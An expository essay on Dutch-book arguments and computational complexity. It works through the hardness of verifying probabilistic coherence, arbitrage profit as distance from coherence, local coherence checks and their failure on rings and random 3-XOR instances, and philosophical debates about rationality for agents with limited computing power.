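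The simplest case has two bets, one on X and one on not-X, each of which costs 1 and pays 3 if it wins. The customer buys both for 2, collects 3 on whichever wins, and makes a profit of 1 without knowing anything about X. Lingamneni takes this case from the philosopher Adam Elga, whose two bets each cost 10 dollars and pay 25. If a dealer offers bets only on basic claims and their negations, finding a mistake is always about this easy, because the customer can sort the bets by claim and compare the prices within each group.

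Now suppose the dealer offers n bets, each on a three-part conjunction such as "Ann is in, Bob is out and the light is on". Each bet costs 1 and pays n + 1 if its conjunction is true. A customer who buys all n bets gains at least 1 if any of the conjunctions is true, and loses n if none is. Buying the whole set is therefore a sure win exactly when "at least one of these conjunctions is true" is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every world. If it isn't a tautology, there is a world in which every bet loses, so no selection from the set is a sure win.

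Every bet loses in a world where every conjunction is false. The one above is false if Ann is out, Bob is in, or the light is off. So to find such a world, the customer has to satisfy a list of three-part "or" statements. Satisfiability is NP-hard even for lists of this kind, and a fast test for sure wins would also solve it quickly.

Some algorithms are much faster than brute force, but the number of steps they need still grows exponentially. The best method that Lingamneni cites needs roughly 2^(0.416n) steps for n basic claims. For 100 basic claims, that is about 3 trillion steps. The computer in the earlier example, which would need 40 billion years to try every assignment, could do this in a few seconds. For 1,000 basic claims, the method needs about 10^125 steps. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about 24 more basic claims with this method, compared with ten more using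 brute force. According to the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture slightly stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, every method will have this kind of exponential growth.

### Dutch books that the bookmaker cannot verify

A coherent agent can give a short proof that its credences are coherent, even when there are very many possible worlds. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any probability distribution matches a list of m credences, then some matching distribution gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds. A coherent agent with 50 credences about 100 basic claims could therefore list at most 51 of the roughly 10^30 possible worlds, with a probability for each. Anyone could then check each credence by adding the probabilities of the worlds where the claim is true. Probabilistic satisfiability is in NP because these short proofs exist.

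A bookmaker can also describe a Dutch book briefly, as a list of stakes, one for each claim. Proving that it is a Dutch book is harder, because the agent has to lose in every world. The natural way to check is to find the agent's best world and see whether it still loses there. This is the maximum satisfiability problem, in which each statement has a weight and the task is to find the world whose true statements have the greatest total weight. It too is NP-hard, even when each statement mentions only two basic claims.

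In Lingamneni's example, the right stakes are obvious, because the customer should buy either one of every bet or nothing. The only hard part is knowing whether there is a world in which every bet loses, so a bookmaker could hold a Dutch book without being able to tell. Lingamneni notes that deciding whether a Dutch book exists is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most computer scientists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, some Dutch books have no short proof, although a bookmaker who designs the bets around a known secret may not need to search for one.

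A bookmaker who will settle for good odds has an easier task. It could test the package on a million randomly chosen worlds, and if the package wins in all of them, worlds in which it loses must be rare. But the actual world isn't a random draw, and the dealer may know things about it that the bookmaker doesn't. The bookmaker would then be gambling on its own judgement rather than collecting a certain profit.

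The same asymmetry gives the agent a defence. Finding one world in which it would gain from a package proves that the package is not a Dutch book. The agent could search for such a world for a few seconds and decline the package if it found none. It would turn down some harmless offers, but it would never accept a Dutch book presented all at once. If a bookmaker spread the bets over months, the agent would have to test each new offer together with all the bets it already held.

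Georgakopoulos and colleagues turn this back-and-forth into a method for checking credences. Their algorithm proposes a list of stakes, searches for a world in which they fail, uses that world to correct the stakes, and repeats. The number of rounds grows slightly faster than the square of the number of credences, so the search for worlds is the only step that can take exponential time.

### Being coherent without checking

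Checking an arbitrary list of credences is hard, but an agent can choose how it produces its credences. Suppose a machine stores a single world, meaning a list of which basic claims are true. When someone asks about a compound claim, the machine evaluates it in the stored world and gives a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This takes about as long as reading the question. The machine can't be Dutch-booked, because a Dutch book must make the bookmaker money in every world, including the stored one, where the machine's price for each bet is exactly what the bet pays.

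A machine that stores a thousand worlds can give less extreme answers with little extra computation. Its credence in a claim is the share of stored worlds in which the claim is true. A set of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of worlds (Dragonevskiy, 2026, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*), and the machine's credences are such an average by construction. It gives credence 1 to every tautology, however long, without proving any, because a tautology is true in every stored world. For claims of this simple kind, it meets the requirement that seemed to need logical omniscience.

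The machine must use the same worlds for every question. If it drew a new set of a thousand worlds each time, it might give rain a probability of 0.51 and then give no rain 0.52. A bookmaker could sell it both bets for a total of 1.03, pay out 1 on the winning bet, and keep 0.03.

Dragonevskiy argues that any agent with bounded computing power can be coherent only to a limited degree, because full coherence is so hard to verify. The machine with one stored world is a counterexample, so the argument needs a further premise that credences must meet some requirement besides coherence.

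Lingamneni's own example is an agent that treats every basic claim as the toss of a separate fair coin, so its credence in any three-part conjunction is 1/8. If a dealer offers it n bets on such conjunctions, each costing 1 and paying n + 1 if its conjunction is true, the agent expects each bet to return (n + 1)/8, so it buys whenever n is at least eight. The set is a sure win if at least one conjunction is true in every world, which takes at least eight conjunctions because each is true in only an eighth of worlds. The agent therefore buys every sure win of this form without knowing which sets are sure wins, but it also buys many sets that aren't.

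In his account, more cautious agents face the hard problem. An agent that refuses to risk any loss will buy a set of bets only if it can recognise the set as a sure win. The same is true of an agent that has no definite credences, only a range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for each basic claim, and that judges every purchase by the least favourable credences in those ranges. Both kinds of agent must either solve an NP-hard problem or pass up guaranteed profits.

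But a coherent machine can still lose money on average, like the dogmatist with the coin, and the machine with one stored world is probably wrong about a lot. With a thousand worlds drawn from a good weather model, it would forecast rain much better, but it would still usually give credence 0 to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

### Constraints and evidence

The difficulty returns when the machine's credences have to be consistent with what it already knows. If it is certain of some statements, they must all be true in every world it stores, and finding even one such world is the satisfiability problem again. The machine can update on new evidence by discarding stored worlds that contradict it, but if that evidence had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, the machine needs to start with about a billion worlds to expect one to survive.

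Bayesian networks, also called belief networks, are a standard way to represent beliefs that depend on one another. A network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. A network of a hundred yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each needs at most 800 numbers, while listing a probability for every possible world would take about 10^30. The numbers in the tables can't conflict, because every Bayesian network defines a probability distribution.

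Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to work out probabilities from such a network. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* states his result for the yes-or-no question of whether a given claim has a probability above 0 in the network. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this question is hard because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Each basic claim gets a probability of 1/2. Each statement on the list gets a variable whose value is determined by the basic claims, and a final variable is true if all the statements are. The probability that the final variable is true is the share of worlds that satisfy the whole list, so it is above 0 only if such a world exists.

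A machine could therefore store perfectly coherent beliefs as a network but be unable to compute its own credences. Lingamneni describes such an agent as unable to "know his own mind". If the machine has to quote prices anyway, it will have to estimate them separately, and those estimates can contradict one another even when the network is coherent.

Without evidence, good estimates take little computation. The machine can simulate the network from the top down, choosing each variable's value at random according to its table. About 10,000 simulated worlds are enough to put a claim's probability within 0.01 of the true figure 95 per cent of the time, however large the network is. If the true probability is tiny, an error of 0.01 is huge in proportion, and *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) discusses why simulation then becomes difficult.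 The number of simulated worlds needed for a given proportional accuracy grows as the probability shrinks, and it is NP-hard even to determine whether any finite number would be enough.

With evidence, there is no such guarantee even for rough estimates. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probability of a claim given some evidence is NP-hard, whether the error must stay within a fixed amount or within a fixed proportion of the answer. *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook chapter, states the fixed-amount result for any error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 is enough to keep the error to at most 0.5. Huggins adds that randomised algorithms can't reliably do better in polynomial time unless a widely held belief about randomness and NP is false.

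Adding an alarm to the network described above shows how even a rough estimate could reveal whether a list can be satisfied. Suppose there are 30 basic claims, and the alarm sounds if the final variable is true or if there is an electrical fault, which has a chance of one in a billion billion. If any world satisfies the list, the final variable has at least about a one in a billion chance of being true. So when the alarm sounds, the probability that the final variable is true is almost 1 if the list can be satisfied, and 0 if it can't. A machine whose estimates were always within 0.4 of the right answer could tell these two cases apart. If it could do the same for longer lists in polynomial time, it would have a fast method for satisfiability.

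This example depends on extreme probabilities, both in the fault and in the variables that others completely determine. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state their hardness result for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins reports that, for networks without such extremes, they found a randomised algorithm that approximates the answer to within a chosen relative error in polynomial time. He concludes that determinism is "the enemy". If he is right, a bookmaker should check a machine's beliefs about contracts, computer code or mathematics, where some facts completely determine others, before checking its beliefs about the weather.

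### Whether the worst case matters

Lingamneni concludes more generally that if P and NP differ, nothing can be a requirement on rational agents unless a polynomial-time algorithm exists for meeting it. He calls this the tractability criterion. He is arguing against the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that agents ought to get as close to ideal rationality as they can, using education, therapy and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni replies that if the exponential time hypothesis is true, an agent can write down in minutes problems that no device can be sure of solving before the heat death of the universe. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence, even though it would be an extraordinarily good prosthetic device.

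*Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that results like these are a weak guide to what machines can do in practice. Real tasks are seldom the worst case, and a machine can often approximate the answer or specialise in the cases it meets. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, yet people have found the exact shortest route for an instance with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that a machine may be able to avoid the hard problem altogether, as an agent does when it declines a suspicious package of bets.

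Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for checking credences in claims that mention at most two basic claims each and whose connections form no loops. Checking is also easy for Bayesian networks that have no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Outside these special cases, most existing programs for probabilistic satisfiability use methods from linear programming, such as adding relevant worlds a few at a time to avoid listing every world.

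Lingamneni replies that the point of avoiding Dutch books in particular is to avoid exploitation by malicious agents, who can choose exactly the problems on which a heuristic fails. He compares this to attacks on websites. A server may use an algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on a few inputs, and an attacker can overload it by deliberately sending those inputs. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concedes the point for Quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. Quicksort is usually faster than its rivals, but an adversary who knows how it works can supply lists that make it very slow.

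I would expect both observations to be true of a superintelligence, in different settings.

A machine that trades in ordinary markets is mostly offered bets that arise from other people's business, so its typical performance matters most. But if it lets strangers propose any combination of bets, it is in the position Lingamneni describes.

Even there, the bookmaker needs a problem that is hard for the agent but whose answer the bookmaker already knows. Experiments that Lingamneni cites found that random lists of three-part "or" statements are hardest when there are about 4.26 statements for each basic claim. With fewer, a program usually finds a solution quickly, and with more, it can usually show quickly that there is none. Anyone can generate lists at the hardest ratio, but a bookmaker who did so wouldn't know the answers either, and so wouldn't know which bets were a sure win.

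Lingamneni's adversary is a greater threat to a machine that relies on approximations than to one that runs a satisfiability program. If the program runs out of time, it gives no answer, and the agent can take that as a reason to decline the bet. An approximation can misprice a bet without any sign that something is wrong. Randomness sometimes helps against an adversary. Quicksort, for example, is much safer if it chooses at random where to divide the list, because an adversary can't then prepare a list in advance that will make it slow. But the best known randomised algorithms for satisfiability still take exponential time.

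Lingamneni himself eventually relaxes the tractability criterion. He suggests that agents should use the best methods they have for a reasonable time, and that agents with more computing power have greater obligations. On this view, an agent that fails to spot a Dutch book spread over hundreds of claims is not irrational.

### If P equalled NP

If P equalled NP, an agent could check any list of credences for coherence in polynomial time, and could test any package of bets before accepting it. A bookmaker could also find and verify Dutch books in polynomial time, so the asymmetry of proof would disappear. The agent would probably benefit more than the bookmaker, since it could correct its prices before anyone saw them. Puzzles built around a secret answer could in principle also be solved in polynomial time.

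Even if P = NP, exact probabilities might still be too hard to compute. To calculate them, a machine has to count the worlds that satisfy a list of statements, which seems harder than finding one. Kwisthout (2007) places the yes-or-no version of this problem in a class called PP, and nobody has shown that P = NP would make every problem in PP easy. Close approximations would become easy, as a result by the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer shows. The machine could also find worlds that fit everything it knew, store a sample of them, and use the sample to quote exactly coherent prices.

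However, a proof that P equals NP might make little practical difference. As Lingamneni points out, an algorithm whose running time grows as the thousandth power of the input's length is polynomial but too slow to be useful.

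## How much a partly coherent agent can lose

The profit from a Dutch book grows in proportion to the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. To compare incoherent agents, we have to divide the sure loss by some measure of the size of the bets.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing by the escrow, the money that one side must set aside to cover the most it could lose on each bet. Their later paper, *Measures of incoherence* (2002), adds a neutral measure that uses the stakes themselves. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. A bookmaker sells it both bets for 1.20 and pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.20. The rate of loss depends on the divisor:

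| Divisor | Size of the two bets | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake | 2 | 0.10 |
| Larger of the two stakes | 1 | 0.20 |
| Agent's escrow (0.60 per bet) | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Bookmaker's escrow (0.40 per bet) | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Dividing the loss by the total stake gives the arbitrage profit, which has the advantage of changing smoothly as credences change. An agent that pays 0.01 for a bet on a contradiction loses all the money it set aside, so its rate of loss by its own escrow is 1. An agent that pays 0.90 for the same bet also has a rate of 1. The arbitrage profits are 0.01 and 0.90, which fits the intuition that the second agent is much more confused. However, Schervish and colleagues found no practical meaning for the total stake, whereas an escrow is money that somebody has to put up.

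A bookmaker with limited funds would care most about how much it must hold in escrow to cover its own losses, which is sometimes zero. For example, an agent certain of a claim pays 1 for a bet that can pay at most 1, so the bookmaker cannot lose by selling it.

### The largest sure profit and the smallest correction

Let p_i be the agent's credence in claim i, and let w_i be 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The bookmaker chooses a stake b_i for each claim, positive to buy a bet from the agent and negative to sell one. Then:

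arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over w of Σ b_i (w_i − p_i) ], where Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

The sum is the bookmaker's gain in world w. The minimum over worlds is the bookmaker's worst-case gain for given stakes, and the maximum over stakes is the largest gain the bookmaker can guarantee.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The goal here is to find the largest number t such that some set of stakes gains at least t in every world. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, but this one has a constraint for every world, so it can be far too large to write out. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep it small by choosing claims that involve only a few worlds. They divide a share's return on one day into four ranges, which gives four worlds but fourteen different claims about which range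 the return will fall in, not counting the impossible claim and the certain one.

In one example, an agent has a credence of 0.4000 that the return will fall in one range, 0.3833 that it will fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it will fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit of each separate bet, sells a third of a unit of the combined bet, and gains about 0.011 whatever happens. The agent could fix this by raising its first two credences by 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount.

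The two figures match because the arbitrage profit always equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest change to any one credence.

The simple half of the proof shows that the bookmaker cannot guarantee a gain of more than d per unit staked if some coherent credences lie within d of the agent's on every claim. At coherent prices, every set of bets has at least one world in which the bookmaker gains nothing. Replacing those prices with the agent's changes the bookmaker's gain by at most d per unit staked, so in that world the bookmaker gains at most that much.

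The other half uses a game. The bookmaker chooses stakes, an opponent chooses a probability distribution over worlds, and the bookmaker receives the expected gain. If the bookmaker chooses first, the opponent replies with the worst world for those stakes, so the most the bookmaker can get is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent chooses first, the bookmaker stakes everything on the claim whose credence is furthest from its probability in the chosen distribution, and earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect the result in a game of this form, so the arbitrage profit equals that minimized gap.

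De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove this equality more generally, allowing conditional bets and credences given as ranges, and they credit Robert Nau with similar earlier results. They observe that philosophers had been measuring sure losses while AI researchers measured distances from consistency, apparently without noticing that the two calculations were equivalent. A different limit on the bets gives a different distance. If the bookmaker may stake up to 1 on every claim, the largest sure profit equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, whereas the arbitrage profit counts only the largest change.

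The equality also shows how an agent can protect itself without finding the inconsistency. It can buy bets for less than its credence and sell them for more. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that such an agent avoids sure loss exactly when some coherent credences fit between its buying and selling prices. So a margin on each side equal to the arbitrage profit is just wide enough. The agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails has an arbitrage profit of 0.15. With that margin, it buys the two bets for 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to exactly 1.

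The agent has to know roughly how incoherent it is, and a wide margin will make it miss good trades. But a dealer who already charges a margin of 0.02 to cover expenses is safe from every Dutch book whose arbitrage profit is 0.02 or less, including those that nobody has the computing power to find.

### Checking credences in small groups

Since checking a whole set of credences for coherence is NP-hard, an agent might check small groups instead. Its credences are k-locally coherent if every group of at most k of them is coherent.

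For a fixed k, this takes polynomial time as long as each claim mentions only a few basic claims. An agent with m credences has at most m^k groups of size k, and each group involves so few basic claims that a computer can list all its worlds. If a single claim could combine many basic claims, even k = 1 would be hard, because the computer would have to work out whether that claim could be true. An agent with 1,000 credences has about 166 million groups of three, which a computer can check easily. It has about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten, which would take about 8,000 years to check at a trillion per second.

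In a single-author preprint, Dragonevskiy connects these levels to bookmakers of limited ability. Such a bookmaker can bet only on groups of at most k claims linked by a recognised rule of inference, such as a claim and its negation, or two claims and their conjunction. Dragonevskiy's "ladder theorem" states that the bookmaker's largest guaranteed profit equals the largest correction that any one of those groups needs. The proof applies the equality from the previous section to each group separately. Raising k never lowers this profit, and for fixed k a computer can find it in polynomial time.

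He acknowledges that other researchers had already established much of this, including the link between sure loss and distance from coherence, the computational hardness of full coherence, and the geometry of local constraints. He claims as new the translation from classes of bookmaker to levels of local coherence, and a prediction based on it. He predicts that a language model trained against bookmakers at level k will become coherent on new examples at that level but not at level k + 1. His bookmakers check less than k-local coherence requires, because they ignore small groups of credences that don't match a rule. An agent could be safe from all of them and still have three jointly incoherent credences that a more flexible bookmaker would exploit.

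### A contradiction that runs around a ring

An agent's beliefs can be incoherent as a whole even when every small group of them is coherent. Suppose 101 lamps stand in a ring, each either on or off, and an agent is certain that each lamp differs from the next. That gives it 101 beliefs, one for each pair of neighbours. Any 100 of them can be true together, because leaving one out turns the ring into a line, along which the lamps can alternate on and off. But since the number of lamps is odd, alternating puts the first and last lamps in the same state, and they are neighbours in the ring, so all 101 beliefs can't be true together.

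The agent is therefore k-locally coherent for every k up to 100. A bookmaker can still exploit it by selling it a bet on each of the 101 beliefs, at a price of 1 per bet. At most 100 of the bets can pay out, so the agent loses at least 1 of the 101 it stakes, or about 0.0099 per unit staked. For a ring of any odd size n, the minimum loss is 1/n per unit staked.

The bookmaker cannot guarantee more than this. Suppose exactly one pair of neighbours matches, and every pair is equally likely to be the matching one. Each belief then has probability 1 − 1/n. These probabilities are coherent and differ from the agent's credences by 1/n each, so the arbitrage profit is exactly 1/n. The same holds for any n certainties that contradict one another only when all n are combined. If every contradiction were of this kind, the hardest ones to spot would also be the least profitable. A bookmaker who staked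 a million on a ring of a million and one lamps would earn just under 1, and the dealer with a margin of 0.02 would lose nothing on any ring of more than 50 lamps.

An agent that does more than check small groups can also find the ring easily. A simple program can follow the links around it and detect the problem in about n steps.

Even a bookmaker limited to three bets at a time can exploit the agent's credences about the ring if the agent will answer more questions. The bookmaker asks for its credence that lamp 1 differs from lamp 3, from lamp 4, and so on up to lamp 100. If neighbours always differ, as the agent is certain they do, lamp 1 must differ from exactly one lamp in each neighbouring pair, so the agent's credences for the two lamps should add up to 1. It has credence 1 that lamp 1 differs from lamp 2, so its credence should be 0 for lamp 3, 1 for lamp 4, and so on, ending with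 0 for lamp 101. But it is already certain that lamp 101 differs from lamp 1, its neighbour. Whatever it answers, some group of three credences will be incoherent. The bookmaker's profit from that group may be as small as 0.0034 per unit staked, about a third of what the whole ring yields, because the agent can spread the error evenly over its answers.

This is roughly the difference between k-local coherence and the relaxations that Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams introduced in 1990 for optimisation problems. Level k of the Sherali-Adams method requires a probability distribution for every set of k variables, and any two of these distributions must agree about the variables they share. The distributions don't have to fit together into one distribution over all the variables, but they do assign probabilities to claims that the agent has never considered, such as whether lamp 1 differs from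 lamp 50. Level 3 rejects an odd ring of any length. Dragonevskiy calls his own levels "Sherali-Adams-style", but on the ring, a check of the agent's stated credences is much weaker than the Sherali-Adams method.

Sum-of-squares pseudo-distributions are even stronger. A pseudo-distribution assigns an average to every expression that combines at most d variables at a time, as if the averages came from a real distribution. The average of any square it covers must be at least 0, since the square of a real number is never negative. Boaz Barak and David Steurer suggested in 2014 that pseudo-distributions could describe the beliefs of a Bayesian with limited computing power. For a fixed d, a computer can search for one in polynomial time, to any reasonable precision.

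### Large losses that pass the local checks

A hidden inconsistency can also be very profitable to exploit. Suppose a building has a million switches and five million sensors. Each sensor is wired to three randomly chosen switches and is supposed to report whether an odd or even number of them are on. A machine trusts every sensor completely, but they are all broken and report "odd" or "even" at random.

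Almost certainly, every group of up to 50 reports is consistent. Any small group nearly always contains a sensor wired to a switch that no other sensor in the group uses. However the other switches are set, some position of that switch makes the sensor's report true, so we can set the sensor aside and repeat the argument with the rest. Yet a standard probability calculation shows that, almost certainly, no setting of the switches makes more than 76 per cent of the five million reports true. If a bookmaker sells the machine a bet on each report for 1, the machine pays 5 million and gets back at most 3.8 million, so it is sure to lose at least 0.24 per unit staked.

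With more sensors per switch, the loss approaches 1/2. Any given setting of the switches makes each random report true with probability 1/2, and with enough reports, no setting makes much more than half of them true. With 150 sensors per switch, at least 45 per cent of the reports must be false, whatever the setting. The arbitrage profit can't exceed 1/2, because treating every switch as a fair coin gives each report a probability of 1/2, and these probabilities are coherent.

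Computer scientists call this kind of problem 3-XOR. Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that sum-of-squares methods fail on large random cases of it, and Grant Schoenebeck proved this again in 2008. Even when d is a fixed fraction of the number of switches, a level at which checking takes exponential time, some pseudo-distribution gives every report probability 1. Sherali-Adams fails at correspondingly high levels. So a machine could use far more powerful checks than k-local coherence and still find nothing wrong with credences that will lose it almost half of everything it stakes.

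Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for solving simultaneous equations, exposes the problem. It combines reports to eliminate one switch at a time. For example, if an odd number of switches A, B and C are on, and an even number of A, D and E are on, then an odd number of B, C, D and E must be on, which eliminates A. The method repeats this until it finds either a solution or a contradiction. For a million switches, it takes about 10^18 simple steps, or 12 days at a trillion steps per second. Checking every group of 50 reports would mean checking about 10^270 groups.

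Elimination shows only that at least one report is false. It would probably find a contradiction even if only one of the five million sensors were broken. Johan Håstad proved that, in the worst case, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list of such reports in which nearly all could be true together from one in which barely more than half could be. A machine might therefore learn that it is incoherent without learning whether a tiny margin would protect it.

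For the related problem 3-SAT, nobody has an equivalent of Gaussian elimination. Each sensor reports that at least one of three things is true, for example that switch A is on, switch B is off or switch C is on. A random setting of the switches makes such a report false with probability 1/8. With 250 random reports per switch, at least a tenth of the reports will almost certainly be false in every world, and this minimum share approaches 1/8 as the number of reports per switch grows. Schoenebeck's result covers this case too, because if an odd number of the three things are true, at least one is. A pseudo-distribution that satisfies the odd-or-even version therefore also satisfies this one.

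Uriel Feige proposed in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove most of these random lists contradictory, no matter how large the fixed number of reports per switch is. His hypothesis remains unproved, and it does not apply when the number of reports grows faster than about the 1.5th power of the number of switches, because efficient methods exist for those lists.

The bookmaker doesn't need a proof either. It cannot lose on a bet that it sells for 1, and if it knows that the reports are random, the probability calculation gives it reason to expect a large profit.

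That also makes the examples less alarming than they look. An agent that knew the reports were random could do the same calculation and give each one a credence of 1/2 or 7/8, which would be coherent. It is exposed only if it is certain, or in some cases nearly certain, of millions of things that it has no good reason to believe. With a credence of 0.99 in each belief, the agent with the lamps would be safe, but the machine with five million sensors would still lose at least 0.23 per unit staked.

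### Whether it helps to become more coherent

An agent that cannot reach full coherence can still reduce its sure losses by getting closer. If it moves its credences some fraction of the way in a straight line towards any coherent set, the arbitrage profit falls by at least that fraction. This is because the arbitrage profit is a distance from the coherent credences, and any average of coherent credences is also coherent.

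Accuracy can improve at the same time. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding up the squares. For the agent that gives 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails, the nearest coherent credences by this measure are 0.45 and 0.55. Its scores before and after the move are:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
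|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The agent becomes more accurate however the coin lands. Joel Predd and co-authors proved in 2009 that, for a broad class of scoring rules, incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better in every world. For the Brier score, the reason is geometric. The coherent credences form a convex shape with the worlds at its corners. Moving from a point outside it to the nearest point on it brings you closer to every corner.

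Dragonevskiy notes that the same geometry applies to any larger shape of this kind that contains all the worlds. The credences that pass a particular set of local checks form such a shape. An agent can therefore correct only the inconsistencies its local checks reveal and still be sure of a better Brier score, even if other inconsistencies remain.

Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel showed that an agent can benefit from going only part of the way to coherence. If it moves its credences directly towards the nearest coherent ones, using a measure of distance that fits the chosen measure of accuracy, each step makes it more accurate in every world. They also showed that some ways of approaching coherence make the agent less vulnerable to Dutch books.

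A more coherent agent can still do worse than a less coherent one. The dogmatist with the coin, for example, was perfectly coherent but lost money faster than an agent whose credences added up to 1.01.

Moving to the nearest coherent credences can lead an agent to worse decisions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* considers a man who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but gives credence 0.2 to both heads and tails. A bookmaker can take 0.3 from him per unit staked. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which would protect him from the bookmaker. Suppose he must choose between one option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a second worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. If he uses his original credence in heads, he picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he moves to 0.5, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8. He would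 do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

The choice of credence matters here, since the agent's original credence in tails would already have led him to the first option. But Konek's general point is that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He argues that Staffel's approach still works with a better measure of practical value, because if that measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approaching coherence is guaranteed to do better on both.

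Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that Bayesian updating can also make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on what it observes. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.01 to a machine being faulty and 0.98 to its not being faulty. These sum to 0.99, so the arbitrage profit is only 0.005. A test then gives a result that is 99 times as likely if the machine is faulty. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each credence separately, they become 0.50 and about 0.33, and the arbitrage profit rises to about 0.084. If the result had been 99 times as likely for a working machine, the credences would have become almost perfectly coherent. An agent that relies on the arbitrage profit being small would have to recheck it whenever surprising evidence arrived.

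## Standards of coherence for agents with limited computing power

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms helped make expected utility the standard theory of rational choice, described a case where following the theory would be foolish. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from what the person already knows, so a coherent agent gives credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. The person has to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking", or whether that would lead to paradox.

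### Charging for thought

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He treated a step of reasoning like an experiment that costs money. An agent should take the step only if it expects the result to improve its decision enough to be worth the effort. Until it has done the reasoning, it can reasonably have a credence between 0 and 1 in a claim that can be proved or disproved by logic alone.

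Suppose a bookmaker offers, for 0.80, a bet that pays 10 if a certain remote digit is 7, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to each possible digit. If it buys the bet without calculating, it expects to get back 1, for a gain of 0.20. If it calculates first, it will buy only if the digit is 7, so it has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 9.20, which is worth 0.92 on average. The calculation is therefore worth 0.72. The agent should calculate if doing so costs 0.50, but not if it costs 2. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, the calculation would be worth 720.

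An agent that follows this rule will knowingly leave itself open to Dutch books when it expects to lose less from them than from the checking needed to find them.

The rule works well for pi because people know how long the standard methods take. But a program that searches for a contradiction among a thousand statements might finish in a second or run for a century, and no general method can predict how long a program will run. The agent could try to estimate the running time first, but estimating also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to estimate.

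A time limit avoids part of this regress. Suppose each second of computing costs 0.01, and half of all similar calculations finish within ten seconds while the rest take hours. Running the program for up to ten seconds costs at most 0.10 and gives the agent a one-in-two chance of the 0.72 benefit, worth 0.36 on average. The agent should therefore start the program and give up after ten seconds, even though it doesn't know how long this calculation would take. But it must have learned from earlier calculations how often they finish in that time, and Hacking's rule doesn't explain how it should learn this.

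### Whether the ideal still applies

Isaac Levi held that limits on an agent's computing power don't change what it ought to believe. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), he distinguished an agent's commitments from its performance. An agent that accepts a set of axioms is committed to everything that follows from them. If the axioms determine the digits of pi, it is committed to every digit, and if it can't calculate one, it has failed to meet a commitment, much as a debtor who can't pay still owes the money. Lingamneni's tractability criterion is the opposite view, since it exempts agents from any requirement that no efficient method could meet.

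Levi's view makes sense of how people treat logical mistakes. Someone who works out the digit will usually say that their earlier credence fell short, not just that it has changed. But the view doesn't help an agent price the bet before it has calculated anything. The ideal credences are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. An agent that imitated them by picking a digit at random would be less accurate on average than one that gave 0.1 to all ten. Ten equal credences have a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better. A random pick scores 0 one time in ten and 2 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.80. Levi doesn't recommend guessing like this, but the example shows that an agent can become less accurate by making its credences look more like the ideal.

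In *Bayesianism for Non-Ideal Agents* (2022), Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring object that some attempts to drop logical omniscience replace it with another idealisation, while others leave the agent with no logical competence at all. They propose a standard that keeps the laws of probability as constraints on credences, but takes into account which inferences the agent's limited cognitive resources allow it to make. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can manage two steps of reasoning, and that B follows from A in two steps and C follows from A in twenty. If the agent gives A a credence of 0.8, it must give B at least 0.8, but it may give C a lower credence, such as 0.3.

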